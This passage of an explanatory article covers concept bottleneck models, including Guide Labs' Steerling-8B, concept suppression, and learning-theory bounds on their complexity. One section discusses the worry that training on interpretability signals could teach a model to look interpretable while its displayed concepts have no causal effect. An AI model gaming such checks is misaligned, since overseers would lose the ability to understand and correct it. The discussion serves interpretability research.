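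Removing a concept is harder than adding one. Subtracting the concept's contribution from every token's total lowers the totals of tokens that fit the concept, but raises the totals of tokens to which it contributed negatively. When Guide Labs suppressed a publishing concept this way, "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. Guide Labs now subtracts only positive contributions and pushes the hidden states away from the concept.

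Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using suppression for safety. After a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, an auditor would look up which concepts contributed to it and suppress them. If the harmful content passed through unknown concepts or the residual, suppressing the named concepts might not remove it. Guide Labs has since started offering an instruction-following version of the model as an invitation-only research preview (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

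### Whether the model only looks interpretable

In *Steerling-8B*, a post in *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected to how Guide Labs trains its concepts. Simulus compares the concept loss to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals that people use to check its reasoning. Simulus argues that a model trained this way could learn to produce readable signals and look interpretable even though the displayed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

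The technical report doesn't discuss this post, but it sets out five conditions for a faithful attribution that serve as a reply:

- **Nativeness.** The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement.** The attribution predicts how the output will change after an edit.
- **Validity.** The edits resemble situations that the model met in training.
- **Interpretation.** Each concept's description matches what its score encodes.
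- **Coverage.** The concepts account for a large enough share of the output, and the designers report the rest.

The first two conditions address the claim about causal effects, at least for the last step. If a user edits a concept score and leaves the other parts unchanged, the totals change by exactly the predicted amount.

However, exact arithmetic is easy to achieve because the residual absorbs any error, as the side channel can in the hybrid post-hoc CBM. The first two conditions would hold even if all 33,732 concepts had random vectors, but the explanations would be worthless. The objection is therefore strongest against the fourth condition.

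Guide Labs accepts that a model can meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. Its example is a concept called "sports" whose score also encodes gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but a reader would wrongly attribute all of it to sports.

The published evidence on the fourth condition is indirect. Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, but Atlas is the only source of labels on this scale, so the figure probably measures agreement with Atlas. Mistral Small rated the concept vectors 3.77, based on whether each concept's name fits the tokens that its vector makes most likely. This checks how the concept affects the output, but not what makes its score rise. Neither test would detect gender information in a "sports" score.

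Ismail and colleagues compared how well probes could detect concepts from the concept layer and from the rest of the hidden state. Probes did better on the concept layer, and the advantage held as the models grew. This is some evidence against simulus's worry, but it shows only that the concept layer contains more of this information, so the rest of the hidden state may still contain some. The independence loss doesn't rule that out either, because it penalises only linear relationships.

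The concept layer also comes after all 32 layers of the backbone, when the hidden state already contains nearly everything needed to predict the next token. If the backbone has already predicted "lease", the concept layer can infer "tenancy law" from that prediction, just as a bird model can infer "black wings" from the species. The contribution of "tenancy law" to "lease" would still be exact, but the concept would describe a prediction that the backbone had already made for other reasons. Guide Labs accordingly doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

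For a stronger test, researchers could have people mark which concepts are present in ordinary passages and check whether the model's scores agree. They could then change one property of a passage at a time, such as the gender of the athletes in a sports report, and see whether the "sports" score stays the same.

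## Whether a concept bottleneck makes a model simpler

The concept layer gives Steerling-8B more parameters than its backbone alone, but it also links each token the model generates to at most 32 named concepts. Whether the model is simpler depends on what we count. A bottleneck could reduce the number of parameters, the range of functions the model can express, the data it needs, or the amount a person has to read. A design that reduces one can easily increase another.

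### Counting parameters

Most CBMs keep the whole backbone, so only the last layers can shrink. If the backbone passes on *d* activations and there are *m* classes, an ordinary last layer has *dm* weights. A linear concept layer with *k* concepts, followed by a linear label predictor, has *dk* + *km*. The bottleneck therefore saves weights only if

*k* < *dm* / (*d* + *m*)

With 512 activations and 200 classes, a CBM can have at most 143 concepts before it has more weights than the layer it replaces. With two classes the limit is one concept, so almost any CBM for a yes-or-no task is larger than the original layer. Models with long concept lists are well past the limit. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 activations to its final layer, which has about 2 million weights for ImageNet, while the concept layer of a Label-Free CBM with 4,500 concepts has 9.2 million. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer adds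 about 4% to the total number of weights.

### The range of functions

A model with many parameters may still be able to express only a few functions. One standard measure of this range is Rademacher complexity, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes as a model's ability to fit random noise:

complexity = average over σ of the largest value of (1/*n*) Σσᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)

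Each σᵢ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip, *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's output for example *i*, and the largest value is taken over all functions *h* the model can express. If the outputs are also +1 or −1, a model that can fit every random labelling has a complexity of 1.

Suppose we have one photograph of each woodpecker species from the leakage example, where "spotted wing" is the only concept. If the score depends only on the concept, both birds get the same score and therefore the same answer. The model can then match both labels when the two coin flips agree, which gives 1, but only one label when they disagree, which gives 0. The complexity is the average, 0.5. If leakage makes the scores 0.62 and 0.58, the model can give any pair of answers, so it can always match both labels and the complexity is 1.

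A short concept list doesn't by itself limit the functions a model can compute, because a flexible backbone can encode any signal in a single unrounded score. Rounding the scores to yes or no does limit them, since ten concepts then have only 1,024 combinations, even though the number of parameters and the number of concepts stay the same. If the concept layer is linear and the list is long, the bottleneck may not exclude any linear classifier on the backbone's features.

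Limiting the functions can improve accuracy on new data or reduce it. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Towards more holistic interpretability*, explain why with a bound of the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + *O*(√(capacity / *n*))

A constraint lowers a model's capacity but may also make the training data harder to fit. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the training error is 0.05 and the capacity term is 0.20, so the bound is 0.25. If a constraint raises the training error to 0.07 and lowers the capacity term to 0.15, the bound improves to 0.22. If the training error rises to 0.13 instead, with the same capacity term of 0.15, the bound worsens to 0.28. Reducing the bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error on new data.

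Huang and colleagues' own constraint applies to CBMs. It groups backbone filters, the units that detect visual patterns, that respond alike, so that each concept can draw on a coherent group. They report that it raised species accuracy on the bird photographs from 60.8% to 66.2%, with less than 5% more parameters and computation. The constrained CBM is slightly larger than the plain one but can represent fewer functions. The argument about the bound also applies to adding a bottleneck to a standard network, but their experiments don't test that case.

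### How fast the error falls with data

The learning coefficient, also written λ but unrelated to the weight on the concept loss, describes how much data a model needs. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory assumes Bayesian learning, in which a model averages over all possible settings of its weights and gives more influence to those that fit the data. With *n* training examples, the expected gap between the predicted and true probabilities is approximately

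error ≈ λ / *n*

With 1,000 examples, a coefficient of 5 gives an error of about 0.005, and a coefficient of 2 gives 0.002.

The coefficient λ reflects how rare low-error weights are. As *t* approaches zero, the share of weight settings with an error below *t* shrinks roughly like *t*^λ. If a model has one weight and the error grows with the square of that weight's distance from the correct value, an error below *t* requires a distance below about √*t*. The share then shrinks like *t*^½, so λ is ½. Each additional weight that the data must determine adds ½ to λ.

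For a regular model, in which different weights always give different functions, λ is therefore half the number of parameters. Most neural networks are singular, meaning that many weight settings give the same function. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the parameter count is then a poor guide to complexity. For example, the model *y* = *abx* computes 6*x* whether its weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Only the product of the weights affects the function, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

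### Four inputs, two concepts and one answer

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, worked out the coefficient for a jointly trained CBM in which every step is linear:

*ĉ* = *Bx*, *ŷ* = *Aĉ* = *ABx*

With *N* inputs, *K* concepts and *M* outputs, the coefficient is

λ = (*M* + *N*)*K* / 2

For four inputs, two concepts and one output, the coefficient is (1 + 4) × 2 / 2 = 5. This is half the parameter count, as for any regular model, since the matrix *B* has eight weights and *A* has two. The result holds only if neither concept is a multiple of the other.

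Without concept labels, the same network has a much lower coefficient. Hayashi and Sawada take the formula from an earlier theorem by Aoyagi and Watanabe, which has several cases. The one that applies here is for *M* + *K* < *N* + *r*, where *r* is the rank of the true *AB*, the number of independent directions it uses. With a single answer that depends on the input, *r* is 1, and 1 + 2 is indeed less than 4 + 1. The coefficient is

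λ = (*KM* + *r*(*N* − *K*)) / 2 = (2 × 1 + 1 × (4 − 2)) / 2 = 2

The difference arises because concept labels restrict which weights the network can use. Without labels, only the product *AB*, a row of four numbers, affects the answer. For example, doubling the first row of *B* and halving the first weight in *A* leaves *AB* unchanged. The data therefore have to determine only four numbers, and half of four is 2. With labels, the first row of *B* has to produce the first concept, so the network can't rescale it. The data must determine all eight weights in *B* and both weights in *A*.

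The coefficient of 5 measures the combined error on the answer and both concepts, while the coefficient of 2 measures the error on the answer alone, so comparing them doesn't show that concept labels make the answer worse. Hayashi and Sawada also analyse a network that predicts the answer and the concepts side by side, with no bottleneck. Its coefficient in this example is also 5 with two hidden units, but with three it is 5.5, slightly worse than the CBM's. In larger networks, either design can have the lower coefficient, depending on the numbers of concepts and hidden units.

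Concept labels can help with the answer alone. If the model already had the correct *B*, it would only have to learn the two weights in *A*, and the coefficient would be 1, half that of the unlabelled network. The bound from Koh and colleagues gives the same ratio when the concept labels contain no noise, because there are half as many concepts as inputs.

### Labelling only some of the concepts

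In a partial CBM, some units in the bottleneck have concept labels and the others are free. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, prove that its coefficient is at most

λ(unlabelled part) + *K*₂(*M* + *N*) / 2

where *K*₂ is the number of labelled concepts, and the first term is the coefficient of a network that has only the unlabelled units. If one of the two concepts in the example has labels, the limit is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. A direct count gives a slightly lower value. The labelled concept has four weights to determine, and the answer has another four, because the free unit can supply whatever the labelled concept lacks.

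| Concepts with labels | What the data must determine | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four numbers linking the inputs to the answer | 2 |
| One | Four for the labelled concept, four for the answer | 4 (limit from the theorem: 4.5) |
| Both | Eight for the concepts, two linking them to the answer | 5 |

According to the subtitle of the 2024 paper, the partial CBM "outperforms naive CBM", but the partial model has fewer concepts to predict. Hayashi and Sawada note that the number of observed concepts differs between the two models. The theorem doesn't show that labelling fewer concepts would produce better answers. The free units also have no names, so a person can't interpret them.

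Both theorems cover only linear networks with one hidden layer. They could still apply to the top of a larger model if *x* stands for the activations of a frozen backbone, which is close to the design of a post-hoc CBM. But a post-hoc CBM usually fixes its concept layer before training the label predictor, and Hayashi and Sawada leave such sequential training as an open problem.

### When the concepts come ready-made

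A theory presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 is more favourable to concept models. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, start from a backbone such as CLIP, which already provides a direction for each concept. Only the label predictor has to learn from the task's data. They compare a linear predictor that uses all *d* activations with one that uses *k* concepts, when both have *n* training examples and the labels contain no noise:

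concept error = (1 − *n*(*d* − *k*)/*q*) · *E*₀ + *n*(1/*d* + (*d* − *n*)/*q*) · ε

Here *q* = (*d* + 2)(*d* − 1), *E*₀ is the error of the predictor that uses the activations, and ε is the part of the correct rule that the concepts can't express. The first term falls as *k* gets smaller, so it favours short lists. The second term penalises incomplete lists, and the penalty grows with *n*.

The table applies the formula to 100 activations and ten concepts, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1.

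| Training examples | All activations | Complete concepts (ε = 0) | Concepts that miss a tenth of the rule (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Even an incomplete concept list helps with 50 examples, but with 90, the activations work well enough that the missing concepts hurt more than the list helps.

The formula understates the benefit of good concepts because its proof treats the weights as if they were trained on the activations and then stripped of the part that lies outside the concepts. A model trained directly on ten complete concept scores would need only ten examples to find the exact rule, so both figures in the third column would be 0. The trade-off would remain, because with ε at 0.1, no amount of data can bring the concept model's error below 0.10, while a model trained on the activations needs only 100 examples to reach zero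 error.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used GPT-4 to propose concepts and CLIP to score them, then kept only those that lowered the estimated error and had scores that varied between images. As predicted, shorter lists gave better accuracy when there were few training images, and longer lists did when there were more.

Concepts can also help when the test data differ from the training data. If a misleading feature such as the background has its own direction in CLIP's space, the theory predicts that concepts pick up less bias from it the closer they are to perpendicular to that direction. The researchers trained models to tell cats from dogs on 1,700 photographs in which most dogs were outdoors and most cats indoors. They removed concepts about the surroundings by hand. The concept model beat a predictor trained on the full CLIP vectors, and its lead grew as the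 training set became more unbalanced.

In 12 more tests, which paired an animal or vehicle with unfamiliar surroundings, the concept model usually led by more than ten percentage points. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because each test used images from only one of the two classes. A model biased towards that class would also have scored well.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a different conclusion from Hayashi and Sawada mainly because only one of the two analyses counts the data needed to learn the concepts. The linear networks have to learn the concepts from the same *n* examples as the answer. The CLIP models get their concepts from CLIP's earlier training, and the formula leaves out the data used in that training. A hospital that uses CLIP's concepts may need fewer X-rays of its own, but the whole system has not learned from less data.

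### What a person has to read

None of these measures reflects how much a reader has to follow. The table below compares the main cases, and its counts per decision include only named concepts.

| Case | What stays opaque | What a person can read | Concepts per model | Concepts per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues | Backbone and most of the three-layer label predictor | Concept scores, and how the grade responds to changes in them | 10 | 10 |
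| Birds, Koh and colleagues | Backbone | Concept scores and linear weights | 112 | 112 |
| Post-hoc CBM, everyday photographs | Frozen backbone, plus a side channel in the hybrid | Concept scores and linear weights | 170 | Up to 170 |
| Label-Free CBM, ImageNet | Backbone, and how CLIP produced the training scores | Concept scores and linear weights | About 4,500 | 25 to 35 for each class |
| M-CBM, ImageNet | Backbone | Concept scores and linear weights | 2,648 | About 5 for 95% of the contributions |
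| AnyBottle, images | Backbone and sparse autoencoder | Concept scores and linear weights | 34 to 447 | 2 to 14 in three examples |
| CW-Net | The planner's processing of sensor data | Concept scores beside the planned path | A set of driving concepts | Those on the driver's display |
| CB-LLM, news generator | Language model and unnamed neurons | Four topic scores and their weights for each token | 4 | 4 per token |
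| Steerling-8B | All 32 backbone layers, unknown concepts and residual | Each named concept's contribution to a token | 33,732 | Up to 32 per token |

A model that uses few concepts per decision can still be too large to check in full. The label predictor for birds links 112 concepts to 200 species with 22,400 weights. The Label-Free CBM for ImageNet has 40 times as many concepts but only 25,000 to 35,000 non-zero weights. In either model, a person could inspect the reasons for one answer but could hardly check every rule the model might apply. In a language model, even one answer can be too long to inspect. A 100-token reply from Steerling-8B could involve 3,200 contributions from named concepts.

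A short list of concepts is useful only if it accounts for most of the decision, which CB-LLM's four topics do not. The listed concepts also have to be correct. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore propose a score that combines the model's accuracy, how few concepts are active for an image, and precision, which is the share of active concepts that are actually present. If a model bases its answer on five concepts and the photograph shows only three of them, the list is short but its precision is only 60%.

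Panousis and Marcos compared several kinds of CBM on datasets with known concepts and found that high accuracy often came with low precision. In a study with human participants, their combined score matched people's trust in the models more closely than the usual measures did. But people can trust an explanation without being able to use it to predict or correct the model.

### The step that gets simpler

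A concept bottleneck simplifies the last step of the decision, from concepts to answer, but only if the concepts are few and their names describe them accurately. A person can then check that step by hand.

The path from the input to the concepts stays as complex as before. In the knee model, a ResNet-18 turns the X-ray into ten concept scores, while the standard network uses the same kind of backbone to produce one grade.

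Simplifying that path requires changing the concept layer itself. The bird model of Saralajew and colleagues partly simplifies it by letting each score depend on only one small patch of the photograph. A person can look at the patch and see whether it shows the belly or the head, although a neural network still computes the score from the patch.
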